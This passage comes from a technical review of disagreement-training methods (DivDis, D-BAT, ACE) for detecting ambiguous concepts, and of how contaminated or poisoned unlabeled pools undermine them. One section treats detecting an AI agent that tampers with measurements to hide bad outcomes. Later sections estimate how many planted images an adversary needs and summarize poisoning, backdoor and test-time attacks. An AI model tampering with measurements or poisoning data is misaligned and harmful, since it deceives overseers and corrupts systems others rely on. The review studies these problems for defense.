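Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Camelyon17, also using the official unlabeled validation images as the pool. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for NoisyStudent, the best of five other methods that use unlabeled data. D-BAT's 88.8% with the unlike pool is slightly lower than DivDis's result, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Nobody knows what the heads' competing concepts were in either experiment. The results show that disagreement can improve accuracy on a new hospital's images, but they don't show that it exposed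 an ambiguity a pathologist would recognize.

The Office-Home results add little evidence. The dataset shows 65 kinds of everyday objects as product photos, clip art, artwork and ordinary photographs. D-BAT trained on product photos and clip art, and the test used ordinary photographs. Filling the pool with artwork instead of ordinary photographs did no harm, but D-BAT hardly improved on ordinary training even when the pool matched the test. The result for ordinary training, which uses no pool, also differs between the two setups, so differences of about one point probably mean little.

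*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) adapts several copies of a classifier to unlabeled test images and uses the copies' gradients to push them apart. On photographs with a mixture of 15 severe corruptions, such as fog, several copies were more stable than one, and pushing them apart helped further. In a separate test with very unequal class frequencies, the method beat an existing one, DeYO, by 0.99 and 1.62 points on two networks. But fog doesn't change whether a photograph shows a dog, so these corruptions don't reveal a second meaning of the labels. The experiment supports diversity as a way to maintain accuracy, which is an easier goal than detecting ambiguity.

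### Two unintended labelings and two architectures

Benoit and colleagues built pools in which two unintended labelings had different mix rates with the intended one. The intended task was to separate CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer from images of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

The unintended labelings came from an automated search by Atanov and colleagues, and weren't features that a person would name. The search looked for labelings that a given type of network learns consistently, meaning that two networks of that type, trained from different random starts, usually give the same answers on new images. One labeling suited a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network with no built-in assumptions about images, and the other suited ResNet18, a network designed for images.

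The source data were about 12,000 images on which all three labelings agreed. Ordinary training on them should lead each type of network to learn the unintended labeling that suits it. Benoit and colleagues trained D-BAT with two pools of about 24,000 images and tested it on new images with the same makeup as the pool.

| Mix rate with MLP's labeling | Mix rate with ResNet18's labeling | MLP accuracy | ResNet18 accuracy |
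|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Changing only the pool reversed which architecture was better. D-BAT trains head 2 to oppose head 1, so its success depends on how often the intended labeling differs from the one head 1 learned. If that rate is 0.5, a head that opposes head 1 on every image is right about half the time, which is close to the measured 55.4% and 56.7%. The overall mix rate doesn't show this problem, because it is 1, the ideal value for D-BAT, whenever the intended labeling always differs from at least one of the others, as it does in both pools.

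With pools between these two extremes, accuracy changed roughly linearly from one result to the other. The effect was smaller for a second pair of architectures. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 76.4% with the pool that suited it to 68.1% with the other, and ResNet18's fell from 79.0% to 58.1%. A poorly matched pool therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy to chance.

Benoit and colleagues designed the labelings and pools to produce this reversal, and they compare the procedure to an adversarial attack. The reversal shows that an architecture can't be judged separately from the pool, but not how often the problem occurs in practice. They tested only D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to be affected too. The loss formula supports this, because in the first pool the mutual information between DivDis's heads would be zero whether they learned the ResNet18 labeling and the intended one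 or the two unintended labelings.

Natural datasets also change the ranking of architectures. With DivDis, a vision transformer pretrained on labeled photographs was the best of ten options on Office-Home, at 70.7%. On Waterbirds-CC, its worst-group accuracy was 22.7%, compared with 70.5% for a similarly pretrained ResNet-50. The two benchmarks differ in task and source data as well as in the pool, so this comparison doesn't isolate the pool's effect.

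Other networks can consistently learn a head's answers even when the head has missed the intended concept, so this consistency doesn't reliably identify a meaningful head. Benoit and colleagues measured it on another CIFAR-10 task with a balanced pool by training pairs of networks on the same labels and checking how often they agreed on new images. Pairs agreed on about 82% of images when the labels came from D-BAT's heads and 81% when they came from DivDis's, compared with 83% for the intended labeling and 63% for a labeling that was random outside the source data. The heads had therefore learned something systematic, but test accuracy was only 60.1% for D-BAT and 57.3% for DivDis.

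### Four features in one image

The collage task of Lee and colleagues tests whether DivDis can find more than two concepts. Each image is a grid of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Any of the four predicts the label in the source data, but they are unrelated in the pool, so every pair has a mix rate of 0.5. The overall mix rate is 0.875, because all four agree in only 2 of the 16 equally common combinations.

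The table shows the accuracy of the best head for each picture, with an upper bound for comparison.

| Picture | Two heads | Four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads recovered more than two did, but they still barely beat guessing on the photograph, where they reached 52.7% with images of twice the width and height. For every pair of concepts, this pool has exactly the makeup that DivDis assumes, so a wrong mix rate can't explain the poor result.

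The results for two heads also suggest that one head learned a mixture. A head that matches the handwritten digit 98.1% of the time can match an unrelated picture at most about 52% of the time, so the other head must account for both the 66.5% on house numbers and the 62.5% on clothing. Someone looking at the images on which the heads disagreed would have trouble telling what the other head had learned.

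The DivDis loss doesn't rule out such mixtures. A head could output 1 whenever an odd number of the first three pictures indicate 1. This fits all the source data, where the pictures always agree, and in the pool it is independent of each single picture. In total, eight labelings of this type fit the source data and are pairwise independent, but only four of them correspond to a single picture. DivDis has to rely on the network's bias toward simple features to find those four.

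ACE has a different problem when there are several concepts. Four concepts produce 14 disagreement groups. If a developer splits a bound of 0.1 evenly among them, a batch of 64 images provides less than one image per group, which rounds down to zero. A bound of 0.5 provides two per group after rounding. Daniels and colleagues trained two heads in all their experiments, so ACE's performance with more concepts is unknown.

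### Measurement tampering

Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on measurement tampering detection, a task where the pool differs from the source data in two ways. An AI agent acts, and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good. The source data are trusted examples, in which the measurements are always accurate. The pool consists of untrusted examples, in which the agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. The intended concept is that the outcome was good, and the unintended one is that all the measurements indicate a good outcome.

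The experiments used two datasets from an existing benchmark. For Diamond in a Vault, the model trained was a 350-million-parameter version of the language model CodeGen, and for Generated Stories it was a one-billion-parameter version of Pythia. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, where the measurements looked good but the outcome was bad, so the bound of 0.1 used for ACE nearly matched the true rate.

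The agent never tampered when the outcome was good, so one disagreement group was empty, and Daniels and colleagues left it out of ACE's loss. This also let them choose which head to keep without labeling any examples, because the intended head must be the one that answers "bad" when the heads disagree.

They measured how well each method separated real positives from fake ones by AUROC, the probability that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They compared ACE and DivDis with three other methods:

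- Fine-tuning on trusted data trains a classifier to separate good from bad outcomes using only the trusted examples.
- Aggregate measurement prediction uses a model's prediction that all the measurements will be positive.
- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a classifier to tell untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples.

Probing did best, with an AUROC of 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories, averaged over eight runs. ACE came within 0.01 of probing on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE also scored below probing but well above the two simpler methods. DivDis beat the simpler methods on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

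The benchmark's creators had reported lower scores for probing, 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the initial models caused the gap, and they warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

Probing has an advantage over ACE and DivDis because it uses the individual measurements and learns from cases in which the agent tampered with some but not all of them. ACE and DivDis treat the untrusted examples as unlabeled, so they could still work against an agent skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt to tamper. The experiment didn't include such an agent.

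Daniels and colleagues point out that the whole untrusted set is also harder than the trusted one, which may encourage the heads to disagree where the two concepts agree. For example, a head could answer "good" only if the measurements look good and the example is easy. This rule fits all the trusted data because those examples are easy. On the untrusted set, the head would then reject difficult examples whose outcomes are actually good. Leaving out one disagreement group would not prevent this.

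ACE's high score on Diamond in a Vault suggests that it rarely rejected real positives there, since a head that did so would separate them poorly from fake ones. But the experiment didn't vary difficulty and tampering separately, so it can't show how much the extra difficulty reduced accuracy. Daniels and colleagues suggest combining ACE with a penalty that makes the network represent trusted and untrusted examples more similarly.

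## Contaminated and deliberately poisoned pools

Some of the inputs in a pool may not belong there. A farm's camera may save frames that show only a muddy lens, or a developer may copy the training folder into the pool by mistake. If the images come from the internet, a stranger may have planted some of them. There appear to be no published experiments on contaminated or poisoned pools with DivDis, D-BAT or ACE. We therefore have to infer how the three methods would respond, mainly from their losses and selection rules but also from experiments on related kinds of training.

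### Copies of the source data

A pool of 400 images with 200 decorrelating examples has a mix rate of 0.5, which suits DivDis. If someone accidentally adds 1,600 copies of source images, the 200 decorrelating examples are still there, but the mix rate falls to 200 / 2,000 = 0.1. A batch of 64 then contains about six decorrelating examples on average, instead of 32.

Exact copies affect DivDis in a particular way. A head that fits the source labels must give the same labels to the copies, so any disagreement between the heads has to fall on the 400 original images. If the heads can tell those images from source images, and labels are balanced, the mutual information is lowest at these numbers of disagreements:

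| Copies added | Mix rate | Disagreements at the lowest loss | False disagreements, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 200 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 250 | 50 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 400 | 200 |
| 1,600 | 0.1 | 400 | 200 |

With 400 or more copies, the loss is lowest when head 2 contradicts head 1 on every original image. Mutual information normally penalizes such an "adversary", but the copies weaken the penalty because the two heads agree on so much of the enlarged pool.

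In D-BAT's loss, the copies reduce the weight of the original 400 images to a fifth. They also push head 2 to contradict the source labels, which the source loss penalizes. With α = 1, the four-cell calculation gives head 2 a probability of 0.53 for the right label on images where the concepts agree, down from 0.67 before the copies were added.

ACE rarely selects a copy, because both heads confidently give it the same label. With a bound of 0.1, ACE still has just enough decorrelating examples. But if a developer set the bound at 0.5, which was correct for the original 400 images, ACE would select 1,000 image-label combinations, and at least 800 would be wrong.

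Copies do little harm when a person labels the most disputed images, because the heads agree on the copies. They do more harm when the images are picked at random. On a balanced MNIST-CIFAR pool, Lee and colleagues found the better head with one label by picking the most disputed image, and with 32 labels by picking at random. In the diluted pool, 32 random picks would include about three decorrelating images instead of 16.

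### Stray images that attract disagreement

A stray image is one the task doesn't apply to, such as a goat or an empty field when the choice is between cows and camels. The source labels don't cover strays, so heads can often disagree about them without losing accuracy on the source data. Novelty detection relies on such disagreement, but it is a distraction when the goal is to detect ambiguous concepts.

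Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, some with ordinary training and some with D-BAT, using an unlabeled pool that contained only the digits 2 to 9. Every pair reached about 99% accuracy on zeros and ones. On artificial images well outside the range between a zero and a one, the D-BAT pairs became uncertain, while the ordinary pairs stayed confident. The D-BAT networks had learned to disagree about unfamiliar images, as the experiment intended, but this could not be detected from their accuracy on the original task.

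ACE looks especially vulnerable to strays because it selects a fixed number of images. In the earlier example, a cow on sand had a probability of 0.24 for group (0,1). A blurred image on which both heads output 50% has a probability of 0.25 for each group, so it can rank higher than the cow. Training on pseudo-labels then makes the heads disagree confidently on the blurred image. If strays make up as large a share of the pool as ACE's bound, they can be the only images selected. The diversification loss can then reach zero while both heads still classify every cow and camel by background.

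DivDis has no places for strays to fill, but strays reduce how much its loss falls when it finds the real ambiguity. In a pool of 1,000 images with a mix rate of 0.1 and balanced labels, the mutual information loss falls by 0.325 nats if one of two background heads learns the animal concept. If the pool also contains 250 strays, and the heads already disagree on all of them, equally often in each direction, learning the animal concept lowers the loss by only about 0.09 nats. With 1,000 strays, half the enlarged pool, disagreement on the strays alone brings the loss to zero.

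D-BAT should tolerate a few strays better, because each one only slightly reduces the weight of an example like a cow on sand in the average. But D-BAT can do poorly when strays make up most of the pool, as it did on MNIST-CIFAR when the pool contained no cars or trucks.

### Captured label queries

Sixteen stray images on which the heads almost completely disagree could take all 16 places on the list that DivDis gives a person to label, however large the pool is. In a pool of 10,000, they would be 0.16% of the images. The person would then have to label each one as a cow or a camel, even an image that shows only a muddy lens.

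Random answers do less damage than expected, as long as a few useful images remain. Suppose the heads give opposite answers on all 16 images, and the person labels each stray by tossing a coin. The animal head gets every decorrelating image right and about half the strays.

| Strays among the 16 | Background head scores higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7% | 12% |
| 15 | 30% | 20% |
| 16 | 40% | 20% |

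Using fewer labels is riskier. Lee and colleagues used only one on MNIST-CIFAR, where a single top-ranked stray example would leave the choice of head to chance.

The simplest remedy is to let the person answer "neither" and move on to the next image. This takes some time but keeps meaningless labels from being counted. Random querying wastes more labels, but it doesn't favor strays, which appear only in proportion to their share of the pool. Lee and colleagues point out that a developer can collect random labels before training, since the choice of images doesn't depend on the heads.

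### What an adversary could try to do

An adversary who can add images but not labels might want to hide an ambiguity, create a false one, waste the person's labels or get the developer to keep the wrong head. The table gives rough minimums, assuming a pool of 10,000 genuine images, a mix rate of 0.1 in that pool, an ACE bound of 0.1 and a budget of 16 labels.

| Aim | Part of the method | Images added | Share of the enlarged pool |
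|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an ambiguity by lowering r to 0.01 | Training, all three methods | 90,000 | 90% |
| Hide an ambiguity behind easier disagreements | ACE's selection | 1,100 | 10% |
| The same | DivDis's mutual information | 10,000 | 50% |
| Create an apparent ambiguity | Training and the list of disputed images | 16 | 0.16% |
| Waste the labels | Ranking of disputed images | 16 | 0.16% |
| Favor one head | Accuracy on disputed images | 9 | 0.09% |
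| The same | Accuracy on random images | Just over 1,000 | 9% |

D-BAT has no fixed threshold at which easier disagreements hide an ambiguity, because added images only gradually reduce the weight of the genuine ones. The figures for disputed images apply to D-BAT and ACE only if the developer ranks images the way DivDis does.

To favor the background head, an adversary would need to add images that this head gets right and the animal head gets wrong. A person could label all of them honestly and still choose the wrong head. Nine such images would outweigh seven decorrelating ones if the heads gave opposite answers on all 16. If the images to label were chosen at random, the adversary's images would have to outnumber the decorrelating ones in the whole pool.

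The smallest numbers are probably too optimistic for the adversary, because they hold only if the added images reach the top of the ranking, which is hard to arrange without knowing the trained heads. In the experiment with zeros and ones, the D-BAT pairs' uncertainty about unfamiliar images varied a good deal between runs, which Pagliardini and colleagues attribute to the many ways networks can become diverse. An adversary would therefore need extra images or a good guess about the training setup.

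An adversary could reach some of these shares in a pool collected from the internet. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites work by Carlini and colleagues on image collections that are lists of web addresses. An adversary could have controlled 0.01% of one such collection, LAION-400M, by buying expired domains. In a pool of 160,000 images, 0.01% is sixteen images, so capturing the label queries looks feasible at that scale, but lowering the mix rate substantially does not. To poison images from a farm's own camera, an adversary would need access to the farm or its files.

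*SAGE* cleans a training set by comparing it with verified examples. If the same method is used to filter an unlabeled pool, with source images as the verified examples, a cow on sand may look as suspicious as a planted image, and the filter could remove the evidence the developer needs.

### Poisoned unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning

The closest evidence comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Modern versions predict labels for the unlabeled images and then train on those predictions, much as ACE trains on pseudo-labels. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) tests an adversary who adds only unlabeled images and wants the classifier to give a specific test image a specific wrong label. The added images form a series, and the wrong label spreads along it as the classifier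 trains on its own predictions.

The attack succeeded 67% of the time when the added images made up 0.1% of the unlabeled data, and 91% of the time at 0.5%. These are averages over three image datasets and three leading training methods, with eight attempts for each combination that Carlini tested. In a larger series of 1,600 runs with less data and shorter training, 51% of the attacks succeeded at 0.1%. Overall accuracy stayed normal, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

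The basic attack requires the attacker to know at least one labeled example. When the attacker knew none, about half the attacks at a 1% poisoning rate produced the intended label, though all of them made the classifier mislabel the chosen image.

Carlini also found that the more accurate training methods were easier to poison, probably because they extract more information from unlabeled data. The attack rarely worked on four older methods, which reached roughly 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding labeled images often made the attack less successful. Against MixMatch, it worked in five of eight attempts with 40 labeled images and in one of eight with 4,000. But against FixMatch, the most accurate method, it worked in seven of eight attempts with either number of labels.

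The main lesson for ACE is that a wrong pseudo-label can spread to similar images and grow more confident during training. But ACE chooses pseudo-labels on which its heads differ, whereas the methods Carlini attacked train on labels to which a single classifier already assigns high probability. DivDis and D-BAT don't use pseudo-labels. The attack also changed the prediction for only one image. To hide the difference between animals and backgrounds, an adversary would have to affect every cow on sand, so 0.1% is not a good estimate of the share needed.

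Carlini tested two defenses. The first groups images that are nearly identical pixel by pixel and removes the largest group. It stopped the basic attack, but an attacker could defeat it by slightly shifting the planted images or changing their colors. The second records the classifier's prediction for every unlabeled image after each pass through the data. If one image's prediction changes and another's changes the same way in the next pass, the first image has probably influenced the second. Planted images stand out because they mostly influence one another, while genuine ones respond to many images.

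This second defense separated planted from genuine images perfectly in every task where the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, the defense still found all the planted images but also flagged about 0.1% of the genuine ones. It roughly doubles the training time, because the developer trains once to find the planted images and again without them. Carlini expects future attacks to get around it.

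A developer could record the heads' predictions in the same way, but should check what the filter removes. The genuine images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, and removing them did not reduce ordinary accuracy. But in a pool with few decorrelating examples, several frames of the same cow on sand might look like a planted group, and they could be the only evidence of the ambiguity.

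Later work has turned to backdoors, in which an adversary teaches a classifier to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tiny fraction of contaminated data can let an adversary control up to 90% of a semi-supervised classifier's test outputs. The paper's defense blurs the images slightly and changes the training to weaken the link between the trigger and the label. It cut the average success rate of several attacks from 84.7% to 1.8% without reducing accuracy on clean images. Blurring is easy to apply to a pool, but it might remove fine detail that separates two concepts, so the defense could still make ambiguity harder to detect.

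*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) extends the threat to networks that learn to group images without labels. The adversary can only add a small share of images to the training set, and the attack relies on transferring from one model to another. If it also transferred in disagreement training, both of D-BAT's separate networks could acquire the same backdoor, so separating them would offer less protection than it seems to. In DivDis and ACE, the heads already share most of their network. A trigger that made every head give the same answer would produce no disagreement for a person to notice.

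### Poisoned labels in domain adaptation

Some of the largest effects come from a stronger adversary who can add labeled examples to the source data. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, attacked several methods that adapt a classifier to unlabeled images from a new domain. One of them, maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), is closely related to disagreement training. Its two classifiers learn to disagree on the new images, while the network they share learns to remove the disagreement.

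The adversary added mislabeled images equal in number to 10% of the new domain's data. The table shows MCD's accuracy after adapting from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits.

| Images added to the source data | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|
| None | 96.2% |
| Mislabeled house numbers | 85.9% |
| Mislabeled handwritten digits | 1.0% |

Mislabeled house numbers did limited damage because many correctly labeled ones outweighed them, but the source data contained no correctly labeled handwritten digits to counteract the mislabeled ones. Both classifiers learned the false labels and agreed on the new domain, leaving the shared network no disagreement to correct. Accuracy fell to 35.9% even when the adversary blended handwritten digits into house numbers at a strength of 10%.

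Disagreement training could fail for a similar reason, even when the mislabeling is accidental. If a few images of cows on sand are labeled "camel" in the source data, every head has to fit those labels, so the heads can disagree less on similar images in the pool. The fall to 1% doesn't carry over directly, because MCD's shared network removes disagreement while DivDis, D-BAT and ACE are designed to preserve it, and because the adversary in these experiments chose labels that shifted each digit to the next one.

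Networks pretrained on a large image collection lost less accuracy. On one task with photographs of office objects, the accuracy of a different adaptation method fell from 84.1% to 59.8%. Mehra and colleagues suggest that pretrained features change slowly, which weakens the poison's effect without eliminating it. They also describe a case in which two solutions fit the labeled data and the unlabeled images equally well, but only one is right in the new domain. A little false information is then enough to make the network learn the wrong one, and concept ambiguity creates the same kind of vulnerability.

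### Attacks on classifiers that adapt during use

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier on the unlabeled inputs it receives after deployment, so an adversary who submits some of those inputs can influence the classifier's answers to other people's inputs. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed that a small set of malicious inputs is enough. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which studies similar attacks on systems that many users train together, describes the earlier attack as working through batches. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages over the current batch, so a few unusual images can change how the network processes the rest of the batch.

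In disagreement training, an image's effect can similarly depend on the other images in its batch. A planted image can displace a cow on sand from the images ACE selects in that batch, and it changes the averages DivDis uses to calculate mutual information. D-BAT's loss treats images separately, but its networks may still rescale their signals using statistics from the whole batch. If the heads are trained once rather than adapted continuously, the developer can inspect the pool first and repeat the training if something looks wrong.

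The 2023 work explored two defenses: training the original classifier to resist adversarial inputs, and making the batch averages less sensitive to unusual images. The second defense could also help with stray images that enter the pool by accident, but it wouldn't stop the heads from learning to disagree about them.

Some early attacks may have made the danger look greater than it is. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed what a realistic adversary would know about the classifier and other people's inputs. They designed an attack that needs no access to harmless inputs, and found in benchmarks that adaptation methods were more robust than earlier work had suggested. An adversary who plants images in a pool faces similar limits, and usually has to plant them before the heads exist.

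*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) aims for a less conspicuous attack, one that changes predictions only for inputs that carry a trigger and leaves other predictions looking normal. If such an attack worked on a set of heads, the person choosing between them could label every disputed image correctly, keep the right head and still deploy a classifier with a hidden flaw.

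## Estimating and correcting the makeup of a pool

A developer needs to know the mix rate to set ACE's bound, choose between DivDis and D-BAT, or notice that copies have diluted a pool. But the mix rate is the share of inputs on which the competing concepts differ, and the developer is still trying to find those concepts.

The pool alone can't determine its mix rate. Benoit and colleagues point out that a network flexible enough to represent every labeling can fit the source data and still label the pool in any way. A pool of 1,000 images with two possible labels has 2^1000 labelings, ranging from one that matches the background classifier on every image to one that differs from it on all 1,000. Any of these could be the intended concept, so the same pool is compatible with every mix rate from 0 to 1. (Copies of source images are an exception, because the source data give their labels.) Collecting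 more unlabeled images wouldn't narrow the range. Every estimate therefore needs either an assumption about which labelings are plausible or some information about the labels.

### Label frequencies and small samples

Records can sometimes supply that information before anyone labels an image. Suppose a share p of the pool images show cows and a share q show grass. The mix rate between animal and background must then satisfy

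|p − q| ≤ r ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

The lower limit holds because, if cows outnumber grassy images, the extra cows must be standing on sand. In the CelebA-CC pool that Daniels and colleagues built with r = 0.5, 86% of the people have dark hair and 38% are men. From these two figures alone, r must be between 0.48 and 0.76. The lower limit is close to the true value because almost all the decorrelating examples are dark-haired women. In a pool with balanced labels, however, the limits are 0 and 1, so they don't narrow down r at all. The developer also has to name the unintended feature and measure how common it is.

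A small random sample of labels also works for balanced pools. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on the source data, labels 100 random pool images and counts the classifier's errors. If ordinary training has learned the unintended concept cleanly, the error rate estimates the mix rate r. Ten errors would put r between about 5% and 18% with 95% confidence. No errors would mean that r is probably below 3%, or that the classifier learned the intended concept.

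Training directly on a few labels may be simpler, but it can work less well than DivDis. On datasets with complete spurious correlation, Lee and colleagues found that DivDis with 4 labels, used only to choose a head, outperformed two methods that trained on 128. Their pools suited DivDis, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

### ACE's validation-loss estimator

Daniels and colleagues estimate the rate without pool labels by assuming that the boundaries of human concepts run through regions with few inputs. Under this assumption, two heads can confidently disagree about cows on sand, which form a separate group, but not about an arbitrary tenth of the cows on grass, because no such region separates that tenth from the rest.

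The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside part of the source data and part of the pool for validation.
2. Train ACE many times with different bounds, varying both the total bound and the bound for the smaller disagreement group.
3. Compute each run's total loss on the validation data, and smooth the results across runs.
4. Take the highest bound at which the loss has not yet risen substantially.

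Losses from different runs are usually hard to compare, because changing a setting changes what the loss measures. ACE averages its loss over the selected inputs in each group, so in theory the loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true rate. From then on, ACE has to select inputs on which the concepts agree. For a correct pair of heads with 99% confidence, two equal groups and a true mix rate of 0.25, the diversification loss would be:

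| Assumed bound | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 1.57 |
| 0.40 | 3.49 |
| 0.50 | 4.64 |

In practice, the curves are less clear. Daniels and colleagues tried the estimator on four image datasets. They report a very strong signal on the two artificial datasets, MNIST-CIFAR and MNIST-FashionMNIST, and a moderately strong signal on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

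The weak point is deciding when the loss has risen too far. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their 20% threshold ad hoc, knowing the true mix rates and the test accuracy. They also describe it in two ways, once as the 20th percentile of the smoothed loss and once as 20% of the loss's range, and these can select different runs. If four of nine runs have nearly the same low loss, a cutoff at 20% of the range keeps all four, while a cutoff at the 20th percentile keeps only one or two and may exclude the highest valid bound. It is not yet known how well either rule would work on a new dataset.

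The estimator also takes a lot of compute. With steps of 0.1 for both bounds, the grid has 35 combinations, and each one requires a full training run.

The estimate fails more seriously when the heads can disagree more easily about something other than the intended concepts. In the earlier example, one head reverses its answers for images from a new camera, which supplies half the pool. The loss then stays low up to a bound of 0.5, even if the animal and background concepts differ on only a tenth of the images. The estimator measures how much of the pool the heads can confidently disagree about, which equals the mix rate only if the heads have learned the right concepts.

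*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) tests whether new data have shifted in a harmful way, using similar classifiers that fit the source data and disagree on the new data. A developer could use such a test to detect that a pool differs from the source data, but it wouldn't give the mix rate either.

Accuracy on held-out source data would be an easier way to choose a method's settings. On the original Waterbirds, where the correlation has some exceptions, Lee and colleagues found that the DivDis settings with high source accuracy also did well on the target data. Source accuracy is much less useful when the spurious correlation is complete, because a classifier that uses only the background gets every source label right. Daniels and colleagues found almost no relationship between source loss and test accuracy for DivDis. For ACE, runs with lower source loss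 tended to have lower test accuracy.

### Collecting and resampling

Once a developer has estimated the pool's makeup, the most direct correction is to change the pool. Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabeled data with a chosen spurious ratio, although they don't test this. For example, a farm could photograph more animals on unusual ground. Unlike reweighting existing images, this adds new decorrelating examples, but someone has to know which combinations to look for.

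Resampling takes less work, but it means either discarding images or duplicating them. To raise the mix rate of the 1,000-image cow and camel pool from 0.1 to 0.5, a developer would have to discard 800 of the 900 ordinary images, leaving 200 in total. Duplicating the 100 decorrelating images keeps the pool large but adds no variety, so a network may memorize them. Either way, the developer must first find those 100 images, which requires knowing both the animal and the background in each picture.

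A developer can usually recognize only the suspect feature, and balancing that feature alone doesn't set the mix rate. The cow and camel pool already has 500 images with grass and 500 with sand, but its mix rate is still 0.1.

Lee and colleagues balanced their pool in this way for the chest X-ray test, in which chest drains are a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. To sample equal numbers of images with and without a drain, they had to know in advance that drains were the suspect feature and which images contained one. The table shows how well each method ranked patients with the disease above those without it, measured by AUC (also called AUROC).

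| Method | All sick patients | Sick patients with a drain | Sick patients without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

The last column, which covers untreated patients, matters most. DivDis raised the AUC for these patients by 0.020. Pseudo-labeling, which uses the same kind of unlabeled data but doesn't train heads to disagree, raised it by 0.004, so most of the gain probably came from the disagreement. But the gain is small, and the gap between patients with and without drains shrank only from 0.187 to 0.165.

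Overall accuracy rose more, from 88.3% to 93.4%. The overall AUC barely changed, so this gain may come mostly from a better cutoff between "sick" and "healthy" rather than a better ranking of patients. Lee and colleagues didn't try a pool with the natural share of drains, so we can't tell from this test how much the 1:1 sampling helped. The results do suggest that developers shouldn't expect disagreement training to remove most of the problem, even if they have identified the shortcut and balanced the pool for it.

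### Blending the losses

A developer who can't change the pool can change the loss. Benoit and colleagues propose mixing diversification losses according to an estimate of the spurious ratio, but they don't test the idea. A simplified calculation shows where it could work. Give DivDis's mutual information a weight w and D-BAT's loss a weight 1 − w. Assume balanced labels and two heads that are 99% confident and free to disagree on any share d of the pool. The blended loss is lowest when

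w × ln[ d / (1 − d) ] = 3.90 × (1 − w)

where 3.90 is the difference between D-BAT's loss for an image on which the heads agree and one on which they disagree. With w = 0.78, the best share is d = 0.75. Other weights give any value from 0.5 up to nearly 1, so the blend can suit pools in that range.

A blend of the two losses can't suit a pool with a mix rate below 0.5. Both losses fall as the heads' disagreement rises from 0 to 0.5, so every blend still rewards more disagreement over that range. ACE is a better choice for such pools because a developer can set its bound at any rate.

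Blending also depends on the estimated mix rate. If a developer sets w for a rate of 0.75 and the true rate is 0.5, minimizing the loss requires false disagreement on at least a quarter of the pool. Even a perfect estimate determines only the amount of disagreement, so a head can still reach the right total by disagreeing about camera tint.

### Filtering and clustering the pool

A filter can remove copies of source data or stray images, but these tasks need opposite rules because copies are too similar to the source data and strays are too different.

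Removing unfamiliar images is the riskier of the two, because decorrelating examples such as a cow on sand are unfamiliar too. If such a filter discarded 80% of the decorrelating examples and 5% of the ordinary images in the 1,000-image pool, only 20 decorrelating examples would remain among 875 images. The mix rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.023, making the pool much less useful even though it would look cleaner.

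Removing familiar images can raise the mix rate. A filter that discards 80% of the ordinary images and 10% of the decorrelating ones raises it from 0.1 to 0.33. Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the mix rate from the number of inputs flagged by methods that detect unfamiliar ones. They warn that these methods would have to avoid flagging inputs that merely come from a different domain, such as a cow on grass photographed by a new camera. But if half of a 1,000-image pool came from that camera and the filter kept all of those images, at least 450 ordinary images would remain beside at most 100 decorrelating ones. The mix rate could then be at most 0.18, and about nine in ten of the remaining images would come from the new camera, which would make it even easier for the heads to disagree about the tint.

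Clustering doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what counts as unfamiliar. If the four combinations of animal and background form separate clusters, the cluster sizes give the rate of each disagreement group, and a person can identify each cluster from a few images. Taking 50 images from each cluster would give a pool of 200 with r = 0.5. Like ACE's estimator, this assumes that sparse regions separate the combinations. If the clusters instead follow the camera or the time of day, sampling them equally may not change the mix rate. A very rare combination may not form a cluster.

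### Making source and pool look alike

Filtering can't stop a head from using the new camera's tint to reverse its answers. Daniels and colleagues suggest penalizing the network when its features for source inputs and pool inputs have different distributions. The shared network would then learn to ignore the tint, so no head could use it. They didn't test this penalty with ACE.

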